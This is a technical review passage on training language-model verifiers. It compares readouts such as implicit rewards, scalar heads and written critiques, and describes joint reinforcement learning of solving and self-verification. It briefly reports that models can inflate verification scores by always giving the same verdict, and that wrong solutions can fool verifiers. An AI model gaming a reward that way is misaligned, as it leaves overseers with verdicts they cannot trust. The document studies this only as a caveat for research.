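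Even a weak generator can benefit greatly from a good verifier. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of writing each step correctly if the earlier steps are correct. It then completes a 20-step solution without a mistake about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator can try each one up to 15 times, the chance of a correct solution rises to over 99.9%, with at most 300 attempted steps.

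Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result for learned verifiers. Their system combines a generator with a verifier and either gives a solution or replies "I don't know". The chance that it gives a wrong solution depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes (accepting incorrect reasoning), while completeness mistakes (rejecting correct reasoning) mainly lead to more "I don't know" replies. The theorem requires a generator that has at least some minimum chance of writing a correct next step on most problems, so a verifier can't make up for a generator that never writes one.

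They also compare two ways to train the verifier. It can learn from transcripts of a perfect verifier working with the generator, or it can make its own decisions and have an expert correct them, which can lead to far fewer soundness mistakes. In their example, the generator proposes a particular flawed step when the verifier wrongly rejects a correct one. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so this flaw never appears in its transcripts. A verifier trained on those transcripts will sometimes reject a correct step and then face a flaw it has never seen.

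For a class with VC dimension $d$ and $m$ training transcripts, a verifier trained by copying must either often reject correct steps or have a soundness error on the order of $d/m$. Training on the verifier's own decisions achieves an error of about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 100$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the soundness errors are roughly 1% for copying and 0.01% for training on the verifier's own decisions. This supports Singh and colleagues' choice to train a verifier on the model's current answers.

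The expert has to point out the first wrong step in solutions that nobody could have collected in advance. Balcan and colleagues describe a way to avoid this when each problem has only a few correct solutions. A developer can list all the correct solutions beforehand and label a step as wrong whenever it departs from every one of them. That could work for a puzzle with few solutions, but most proofs can be written in too many ways.

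## How a verdict is read out of a language model

According to Premise 4, adding verification to training yields accurate verdicts without making a model worse at solving problems. The simplest version is supervised training on a fixed set of answers that already have verdicts. A developer first has to choose a *readout*, a way of turning the network's output into a score. Two verifiers with the same starting weights and training data can behave very differently if their readouts differ.

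### Four readouts

After processing a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the network's last layer contains a list of numbers called the *hidden representation*, $h(x, y)$. The model normally uses these numbers to score possible next tokens. There are four common ways to get a verdict:

| Readout | Score | What training has to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | $\beta \ln \dfrac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ | To raise the probability of good answers relative to bad ones |
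| Scalar head | $u \cdot h(x, y)$ | Weights $u$ that separate good answers from bad ones |
| "Yes" token | $p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, q)$ | To answer a question about correctness in one word |
| Written critique | $\dfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k, q)$ | To write critiques that lead to the right verdict |

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, $q$ is a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are critiques that the model samples. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for the implicit reward and the scalar head. The other two formulas come from Zhang and colleagues.

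The implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. Suppose training raises the probability of answer A in the notebook problem from 0.002 to 0.003 and lowers answer B's from 0.030 to 0.010. With $\beta = 1$, A's reward is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ and B's is $\ln(1/3) = -1.10$. The verifier correctly ranks A above B, but the model is more than three times as likely to write B.

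The "Yes" token is closer to a scalar head than it looks. The model scores every token by multiplying the hidden representation by that token's own weights, so the log odds of "Yes" against "No" are

$$\ln \frac{p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, q)}{p_\theta(\text{No} \mid x, y, q)} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h(x, y, q)$$

Reading the verdict from the "Yes" token amounts to using a scalar head with pretrained weights, whereas a new scalar head has to learn its weights $u$ from scratch. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the "Yes" token did about as well as a new scalar head or slightly better.

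Unlike the other readouts, a written critique lets the model write out calculations before its verdict, so the hidden representation behind the verdict can reflect them. Any single critique can contain mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues averaged the verdicts from 32 critiques by default.

### Verifying without learning to generate

Implicit rewards tend to rank answers less accurately than scalar heads, even when both start from the same model and use the same data and loss. The usual loss takes a good answer $y^+$ and a bad answer $y^-$ to the same prompt and minimises

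$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. The loss is small when the good answer scores well above the bad one.

Razin and colleagues proved that a model using implicit rewards does not have to learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. Some researchers had suggested that implicit rewards do worse because they require the model to learn more. This seemed plausible because raising an answer's implicit reward also raises its probability.

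Their theorem concerns a verifier that scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong one. If $C(x)$ is the set of correct answers to prompt $x$, an implicit reward can achieve this even when

$$p_\theta(C(x) \mid x) \le p_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

We can build such a model by multiplying only the correct answers' probabilities by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. Rescaling shifts every reward by the same amount, so the correct answers' rewards stay exactly $\delta$ higher. If the original model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts and $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is 10, the new model writes one at most ten times in a billion, but it still ranks every pair correctly by reward.

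The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes, one a valid cycle and the other not.

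| | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the scalar head on new pairs, but the same model could not produce a correct cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on. This result is the reverse of Premise 3, since it shows that learning to verify need not teach a model to generate, even when the verdict comes from the probabilities the model uses to write. The invalid routes came from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can recognise its own mistakes.

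### Why implicit rewards follow the wording

If having to generate is not the problem, something else must explain the lower accuracy. Razin and colleagues examined how one training step on a pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of a different answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they held the hidden representations fixed and let training change only the final layer. For a scalar head, the change is

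$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x, \bar y) \cdot \big(h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The new answer's score rises if its hidden representation points more in the direction of the good answer than of the bad one. The choice of words matters only through that representation. Since hidden representations tend to encode meaning, two phrasings of the same answer usually rise and fall together.

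The formula for the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes in proportion to how similar the hidden representations are just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. For a token $a$ in the new answer and a token $b$ in the training answer, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a \mid \text{context of } b) - p(b \mid \text{context of } a) + \sum_t p(t \mid \text{context of } a)\, p(t \mid \text{context of } b)$$

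The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they are not. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.5, "right" 0.4 and "wrong" 0.1. The final sum is then 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If a good training answer uses "correct" and the new answer does too, $\rho = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42$, and the new answer's reward goes up. If the new answer uses "right" instead, $\rho = 0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.42 = -0.48$, and its reward goes down. The probabilities of next tokens must add up to one, so training that favours one word takes probability from its synonyms.

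A second theorem describes an extreme case in which every answer is a single token and the hidden representations stay fixed. An implicit reward's accuracy is then exactly 50% on pairs where neither answer appeared in training, however long training lasts. The difference between the rewards of two unseen tokens stays at its starting value of zero, so every such pair is a tie. A scalar head, however, can rank unseen tokens correctly if their hidden representations separate good from bad in the same way as those in the training set.

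Real answers are longer, but they show the same weakness. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which counted as good, and four that disagreed. After training, both readouts ranked these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When they replaced the responses with paraphrases, the scalar head still got every pair right, but the implicit reward got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing. Training had pushed the rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction, as expected from the negative coefficient.

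### Rewording and new domains

Razin and colleagues then ran a larger comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of verifiers on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat responses, and another on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. Training could change all the weights, unlike in the theory. The table gives average accuracy at picking the better of two responses.

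| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New solutions from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

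The implicit reward's accuracy differed most between two sets of mathematics solutions. It was almost perfect on solutions from its training source and close to chance on solutions in a different style. Chat responses show a smaller gap in the same direction. Even ordinary test responses differ in wording from the training responses, which may explain why the scalar head also did better on them.

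The implicit reward did about ten points better than the scalar head when verifiers trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for later work, but the result shows that scalar heads don't always generalise better. The verifiers trained on mathematics don't help to compare the two, because both kinds did little better than chance on chat and code.

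The researchers also ruled out two other explanations for the gap. The first was that the implicit reward depends on hidden representations from the middle of an answer, before its full meaning is clear, but a scalar head that used every intermediate representation kept its advantage. The second was the division by $p_{\text{ref}}$, but removing $p_{\text{ref}}$ did not close the gap. Their main conclusions about scalar heads also held for the "Yes" token, as expected from the similarity between the two formulas.

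The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same weakness when a different model writes the answers. In that case, the accuracy of implicit rewards falls by up to 7%. An implicit reward needs less compute than any other verifier, because the generator's own probabilities supply the score. But this weakness is a serious drawback for joint training, because an overseer needs a verifier that rejects answer B however it is phrased.

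### Training on solutions and verdicts together

The other three readouts allow a more direct form of joint training, in which the model practises writing solutions and also practises judging them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used an early version of this at OpenAI. They collected 8,500 school-level word problems, a dataset called GSM8K that later studies have used widely. Their method had three steps:

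1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the written solutions, going through the data only twice so that its answers stay varied.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a separate verifier on these labels, starting from the fine-tuned generator.

The verifier was a language model with a scalar head that multiplied the model's score for one reserved token by a learned number and added a second learned number. The verifier made a prediction after every token of a solution, which eventually worked better than making a single prediction for the whole solution.

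The training objective added the verifier's loss to the ordinary language-modelling loss, weighted equally. The training data contained equal amounts of human-written and sampled solutions. Since there were 100 sampled solutions for every human-written one, each human-written solution was repeated 100 times.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this objective with training on the labels alone. They called adding language modelling "a strict improvement" and suggested that learning more about how solutions are written should help the verifier distinguish between them. This agrees with classical work on weighted hybrid objectives, where a generative term often improves a discriminative learner.

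The experiment supports only half of Premise 4. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and the verifier as separate networks to stop the generator from overfitting, and they used the verifier only for its scores. They didn't report whether learning to verify made the verifier better or worse at solving problems.

They also found signs that the verifier did not check solutions very thoroughly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which they took as a hint that verifiers often rely on rough cues. Choosing the top-scoring solution worked better as the number of candidates grew to about 400, then worse. More candidates make it more likely that a wrong one happens to fool the verifier.

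Zhang and colleagues removed the scalar head in 2024 and trained verdicts and solutions in the same format, as text to predict. Their loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{verify}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{solve}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{verify}}$ covers verdicts, with or without critiques, and $L_{\text{solve}}$ covers correct solutions. Setting $\lambda = 0$ trains only a verifier.

Adding solutions improved verification on all their tasks, two kinds of word puzzle and GSM8K. It helped both the one-word verifier and the one that writes critiques. Too much weight on solutions made verification worse again, so an intermediate balance was best, as in many of the classical hybrids. On GSM8K, $\lambda = 1/4$ worked well, and they used $1/3$ for the puzzles.

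In this study, models trained on critiques as well as solutions were also more likely to produce at least one correct solution in several attempts than models trained on solutions alone. The gain was larger on the word puzzles, where a program wrote flawless critiques, than on GSM8K, where another language model wrote them and sometimes made mistakes. These results directly support both halves of Premise 4, although producing one correct solution in several attempts is easier than getting the first one right.

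The GSM8K verifiers, however, were smaller Gemma models that judged solutions written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, not their own. Using a Gemma verifier that writes critiques to pick the best of 16 solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. This shows that a small trained verifier can catch a larger model's mistakes, but it does not test Premise 5.

If a model writes a critique and then a yes-or-no verdict, half of the verdicts will be right by luck, so keeping only the critiques with correct verdicts retains many bad ones. To get better critiques for training, Zhang and colleagues showed the critic a correct solution while it wrote. They hid that solution from the verifier during training because it wouldn't be available when the verifier was used.

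Both methods are now dated. Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues' verifiers had at most 9 billion parameters. Developers of generative verifiers now often start from a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and some use reinforcement learning to improve the verdicts. *RightDiff* (November 2026) lists RM-R1, JudgeLRM and FARE among the reasoning verifiers trained on critiques or with reinforcement learning. Recent joint methods, such as those of Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues, also use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers instead of training on a fixed mixture of solutions and verdicts.

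### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Scalar heads and generative verifiers have different strengths, which at first sight resemble the classical trade-off. In their work on GRAM, Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same 400,000 pairs of responses, then tested them on new pairs from the same source and on RewardBench, which covers different material.

| Base model | Test data | Scalar head | Generative verifier |
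|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same source | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Same source | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RewardBench | 72.8% | 78.8% |

The scalar head was about three points better on familiar data, but the generative verifier was about six points better on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues think the ranking loss gives such a strong signal that a scalar head overfits easily. The generative verifier has a harder task, because it must process an instruction and two responses together before naming the better one. This difference also makes the results harder to interpret, because the generative verifier could compare the two responses directly, while the scalar head had to score each one without seeing the other.

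These results do not test Ng and Jordan's theory, because both verifiers are discriminative learners in the classical sense. They differ in their output format and in how much of the model's pretrained knowledge that format draws on. Ng and Jordan also kept the type of data fixed and varied the amount, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly contrast familiar with unfamiliar data.

The implicit reward suggests what a proper test would look like. Suppose one language model learns the distribution of correct answers and another learns the distribution of all answers, correct or not. By Bayes' rule,

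$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{correct})}{p(y \mid x)} = \ln p(\text{correct} \mid x, y) - \ln p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

The left-hand side has the form of an implicit reward with $\beta = 1$. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so ranking answers by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of being correct. A developer could fit the ratio generatively, by training each model to imitate its set of answers, or discriminatively, by training the ratio to rank answers correctly. The two fits would be a matched pair, like naive Bayes and logistic regression, and could be compared at many training set sizes. Razin and colleagues used only the discriminative fit, and the comparisons of scalar heads with generative verifiers also omit the generative fit.

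One of Wang and colleagues' baselines used joint training, adding a language-modelling loss to the scalar-head verifier much as Cobbe and colleagues had done. With the 8B model, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.7% on familiar data and from 74.1% to 77.4% on RewardBench. With the 3B model, it fell on both, from 68.3% to 65.6% and from 72.8% to 71.2%. Joint training therefore does not always bring the benefit that Cobbe and colleagues found. The pattern fits Kasa and colleagues' suggestion that two related tasks help each other when the model is large enough for both, though two models are too few to establish it.

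### Learning from fewer labels

Generative verifiers can need far fewer labels than scalar-head verifiers. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers that judge a solution step by step, both started from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The scalar-head version was trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematics solutions. The generative version, ThinkPRM, was trained on 1,000 written critiques covering about 8,000 labels.

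ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors in mathematics solutions and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. It was also better at choosing solutions outside mathematics, by 8% on physics and 4.5% on programming, but these differences amount to only about seven of 86 physics questions and nine of 200 programming problems.

ThinkPRM learned from more information than its number of labels suggests. A larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the critiques, and Khalifa and colleagues kept only those whose verdict on every step matched the human labels. Each critique gave ThinkPRM a worked example of how to check a solution, while the scalar head received only a correct-or-wrong mark for each step.

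ThinkPRM also started with much of the ability it needed. Before fine-tuning, the same reasoning models often failed to give a usable verdict because they repeated themselves, reached the length limit or solved the problem from scratch instead of judging the solution. Training on just 1,000 critiques raised the smallest model's score by more than 70 points. The training probably taught the model to apply what it could already do and to finish with a clear verdict, since so few examples could hardly have taught it mathematics.

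Label quality also mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered critiques only by whether the verdict on the final answer was right, they kept almost twice as many but trained a much worse verifier. This filter can accept a critique that misjudges several steps but still reaches the right overall verdict.

Wang and colleagues found a similar saving when they adapted GRAM to judge summaries. With 3,000 labelled comparisons it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a verifier that trained on 92,000. In a related experiment with 5,000 labels, what the model had learned from unlabelled responses made a large difference:

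| Unlabelled training | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General responses without summaries | 67.4% |
| General responses including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

This result is closer to the classical idea of learning from unlabelled inputs than most results about language models are. The model gained more the closer the unlabelled responses were to the final task.

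ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they give an overseer little information about how confident to be in a verdict. After ThinkPRM judges one step to be wrong, it also becomes more likely to reject later steps, even if they are sound.

### Evidence from many subjects

Most comparisons of verifiers use mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to 14 subjects, including law, health and history, with questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The four verifiers it compares were trained from the same base model. Two have scalar heads and two are generative, and one of each kind judges the whole solution while the other judges every step.

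Lee and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that in mathematics generative verifiers beat scalar heads, and that scalar heads did better when judging each step than when judging whole solutions. Across the 14 subjects, the generative verifier that judged whole solutions did best, the two scalar-head versions were about equal, and the generative verifier that judged each step did worst. These results suggest that generative step verifiers may not generalise better than scalar heads to subjects far from mathematics, although the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that they tend to generalise better.

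One reason is that a step verifier that accepts a solution only if every step passes has more chances to make a mistake as the solution gets longer. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently each time, it will reject 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and 64% of flawless fifty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a step verifier's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a verifier that judges the whole solution stays below a fixed limit.

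A second reason concerns solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench. Step verifiers usually rejected these, and Lee and colleagues count the rejections as errors because a reasoning model can notice a mistake and recover from it. But their definition also covers solutions that reach the right answer by luck, like answer D in the notebook problem. An overseer who cares about the reasoning would want the verifier to reject those, so part of the step verifier's apparent weakness on these solutions may be desirable.

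The training data also put the generative step verifier at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if it agreed with the existing step labels, and a critique of a long solution has more chances to disagree. This filter removed most critiques of long solutions, so the verifier was trained on few of them. The labels also contained errors because a language model had produced them.

Generative verifiers again learned more than scalar heads from limited training data. When each verifier trained on one subject instead of all 14, the scalar heads became much less accurate, while the generative verifiers lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. All the training was supervised, so the results don't show how verifiers trained with reinforcement learning would compare.

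### Comparisons at equal compute

Writing critiques takes longer than computing a scalar score. Lee and colleagues measured about 0.057 seconds per solution for the generative verifier that judged whole solutions, writing ten critiques of each, and 0.0005 seconds for a scalar head, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. A fair comparison should therefore account for other uses of the extra computation.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison on competition mathematics in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. The same 32-billion-parameter model wrote all the solutions. Checking 32 solutions with their 1.5-billion-parameter scalar-head verifier added 2% to the compute used to write them. Checking solutions with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, took about one and a half times as much compute as writing them, even with a single critique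 of each. Much of that difference comes from the size of the verifiers rather than their output format.

With 32 solutions to each problem, the scalar head worked best in combination with a vote:

| How to choose the final answer | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Take a single solution | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Take the most common answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Take the solution with the highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
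| Add up the scores for each answer | 68.8% | 65.0% |

On AIME 2025, picking the highest-scoring solution did almost six points worse than a simple vote, because a large set of solutions often includes a wrong one with a very high score. Adding up the scores for each answer protects against this, since one misjudged solution can't outweigh many others.

At equal computing time, the best combination of scalar head and vote beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 percentage points. This lead occurred at 13.8 minutes and had shrunk to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. Beyond about 22.5 minutes, Heimdall was better. The scalar head does better with less computing time mainly because it leaves more computation for writing solutions. Montgomery and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to write eight solutions and score them with the scalar head is enough for only about three solutions with one critique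 each.

This is strong evidence that scalar heads can choose among many solutions with little compute. It is weaker evidence of their value for oversight, where the task is often to judge one particular answer. Most of the accuracy in the table comes from the vote, which doesn't explain to an overseer what is wrong with a rejected solution.

More recent benchmark results do not consistently favour one format either. *Think Twice* (2025) describes scalar heads as competitive but levelling off. The strongest in its comparison, with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a verifier notices small errors and ignores differences in style. A small generative verifier, JudgeLRM-7B, did worse overall than even the weaker scalar heads. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a newer scalar head with only 8 billion parameters at 82.6% on RM-Bench, so the levelling off was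 not a limit of the format.

Several new designs combine the two. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) points out that when a model learns critiques and scores as separate tasks, nothing ensures that the critiques improve the scores. Its method, LatentRM, trains the reasoning to make the final score more accurate. It outperformed scalar, generative and earlier combined verifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data.

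## Reinforcement learning on solving and checking with one set of weights

The supervised experiments left part of Premise 4 untested, because their verifiers mostly judged other models' solutions. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train one set of weights both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. In mathematics, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, adding verification training has mostly left problem-solving unharmed or slightly improved it. The verdicts improve too, but some headline gains are inflated because a model can score well by giving the same verdict every time.

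### One training step

A joint training step has to produce verification exercises as well as solutions. Chen and colleagues build the exercises in five stages:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 mathematics questions.
2. A program labels each of the 1,024 answers by comparing it with the reference answer.
3. A filter removes malformed and overlong answers, along with every question that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest it picks 128 answers, half correct and half wrong, spread over many questions.
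4. The same model reads each selected answer next to its question and writes eight verdicts.
5. Verdicts that agree with the label earn a reward, and training makes them more probable.

Suppose the filter selects the notebook problem's answer B, which omits the pen, and two of the eight verdicts reject it. With a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each rejection then has an advantage of +1.73 and each acceptance −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the reasoning that led it to reject the answer. If all eight verdicts had accepted answer B, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the label.

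In joint training, the labels from stage 2 also serve as rewards for the answers themselves.

The filter balances correct and wrong answers because most answers are wrong early in training and most are right later. Without balancing, a model could earn most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict. The filter also drops questions that the model always fails, which Chen and colleagues consider too hard to teach it much. The model therefore gets no practice at judging answers to problems beyond its ability, where it should reject every answer it writes.

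Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, tried to correct the imbalance through the size of the reward. If $G_c$ of the $G$ sampled answers to a problem are correct and $G_i$ are wrong, a verdict earns

$$\hat r_v = \begin{cases} 2G_i/G & \text{for accepting a correct answer} \\ 2G_c/G & \text{for rejecting a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{for a wrong verdict} \end{cases}$$

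If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, accepting a correct answer earns 0.5 points and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. Accepting all eight answers earns the same total, 3 points, as rejecting all eight. But all correct verdicts on the same answer earn the same amount, and the advantage formula cancels that amount when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. By the paper's own formulas, the weighting should therefore have no effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues nonetheless report that it made their 7-billion-parameter model a more accurate verifier, and the reason is unclear.

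### Why a verifier should train on current answers

The main argument for joint training is that it can reduce *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a generator produces, and a separate verifier trained on other models' solutions may never have been trained on any like them. A model that checks its own work can be trained on its latest solutions throughout.

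Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for this mismatch in an outside verifier with 8 billion parameters. They measured the correlation between the verifier's scores and the correctness of solutions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The correlation was 0.449 for solutions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 0.423 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.375 for their own model. The lower correlation for their own model fits the argument, but the drop from Qwen's figure is modest, and the verifier was not very accurate on any of the three.

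They also let each method choose among 16 solutions to every problem. Their 7B model reached 87.2% on MATH500 using its own verdicts, compared with 86.0% for a plain majority vote and 85.0% for the outside verifier. The comparison is uneven because their method adds the verdicts to a vote, while the outside verifier picks the highest-scoring solution. Montgomery and colleagues found that picking the top score did worse than a vote on AIME 2025, so the selection rule may explain some of the outside verifier's poor result.

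*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. Its method, RISE, adds 128 verification exercises to every 1,024 problems. One version used the model's current answers for these exercises, while another used the same amount of verification data but took the answers from a finished model that had trained only on solving. Both versions solved problems about equally well, but the second was clearly worse at judging its own answers. The mismatch that caused this was fairly small, since the finished model belonged to the same family and had trained on the same problems.

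The exact age of the answers seems to matter less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept answers from the last 60 training steps and found similar accuracy when they kept them for somewhat shorter or longer periods. Longer periods gave slightly lower accuracy late in training, and a period of 20 steps made training less stable.

### Training on verdicts alone

Training a model to judge its own answers can also make it better at judging other models' answers. Chen and colleagues showed this in February 2026, in experiments that separate solving from verifying more fully than most. They trained two copies each of the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers and the other only for correct verdicts on its own answers. The table shows how accurately each copy then judged solutions by a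 different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Before training | After training on solving | After training on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in verification. Results for the two smaller models support this, since training on solving left the 1.5B model's verdicts almost unchanged and made the 3B model's worse. But it raised the accuracy of the 7B model's verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training on verdicts. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the exception matters because it is the largest of the three, and developers deploy much larger models.

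The reverse effect was more surprising, because models that were never rewarded for solving problems solved about as many as models trained only to solve them, and did so with shorter responses. The figures below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Trained on solving | Tokens per answer | Trained on verdicts | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
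| 3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

The averages don't show that training on verdicts gave worse results than training on solving on some benchmarks. On AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems from 2025, the 7B model scored 11.7% after training on verdicts and 18.1% after training on solving. On AMC23, an easier competition, it scored almost six points lower after training on verdicts. Short answers may hurt performance on hard problems, since the model trained on verdicts used 1,369 tokens per AIME25 problem and the other used 6,397. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the shorter answers did better on the 2024 edition of the same competition.

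"About as good as generation training" is also a weaker result than it sounds, because generation training achieved little here. The main comparison omits the untrained models, but in a separate experiment with the 1.5B model, using a majority vote on MATH500, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the one trained on solving 54.2% and the one trained on verdicts 55.2%. At 7B, Chen and colleagues' generation-trained model solved 70.9% of MATH500, while *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.0% for the same starting model before any further training. Different prompts and sampling settings could explain that difference, but a stronger generation-trained baseline might well have beaten training on verdicts.

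Chen and colleagues think that learning to judge answers helps a model solve problems because it learns to notice when its own reasoning is going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and insert mistakes, then asked each model to continue from there. The model trained to judge answers reached the right answer much more often than the model trained to solve problems, which did only slightly better than the untrained model.

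*S2R* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation. It reports that existing models, when asked to verify an answer, tended to solve the problem again and compare results. If Chen and colleagues' models do the same, rewarding correct verdicts partly rewards correct solving. But if so, practice at solving should also improve verdicts, and it did so only at 7B.

### Mixing the tasks or alternating between them

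Chen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training in three ways. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both tasks in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps on verdicts, then 600 on solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between the two tasks did best at every size, while mixing both in every step made the 7B model worse. Its score fell on two small benchmarks, from 65.3% to 59.2% on AMC23 and from 18.1% to 9.8% on AIME25, but its average on the other four rose by a point. AIME25 has 30 problems, so one problem changes the overall average by about half a point.

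Other groups have mixed the tasks without such a loss. Chen and colleagues based their mixed version on the method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who found that it improved problem-solving in both of their models. Liu and colleagues varied the number of verification exercises from none to as many as there were problems. As the number rose, problem-solving improved, dipped slightly and improved again, while verification improved throughout.

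If mixing did harm Chen and colleagues' 7B model, one possible cause is *interference*, where an update that helps one task hurts the other because both use the same weights. Alternating gives each update a single goal, but a later phase can still undo part of what the model learned in an earlier one. This explanation is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not measure interference directly.

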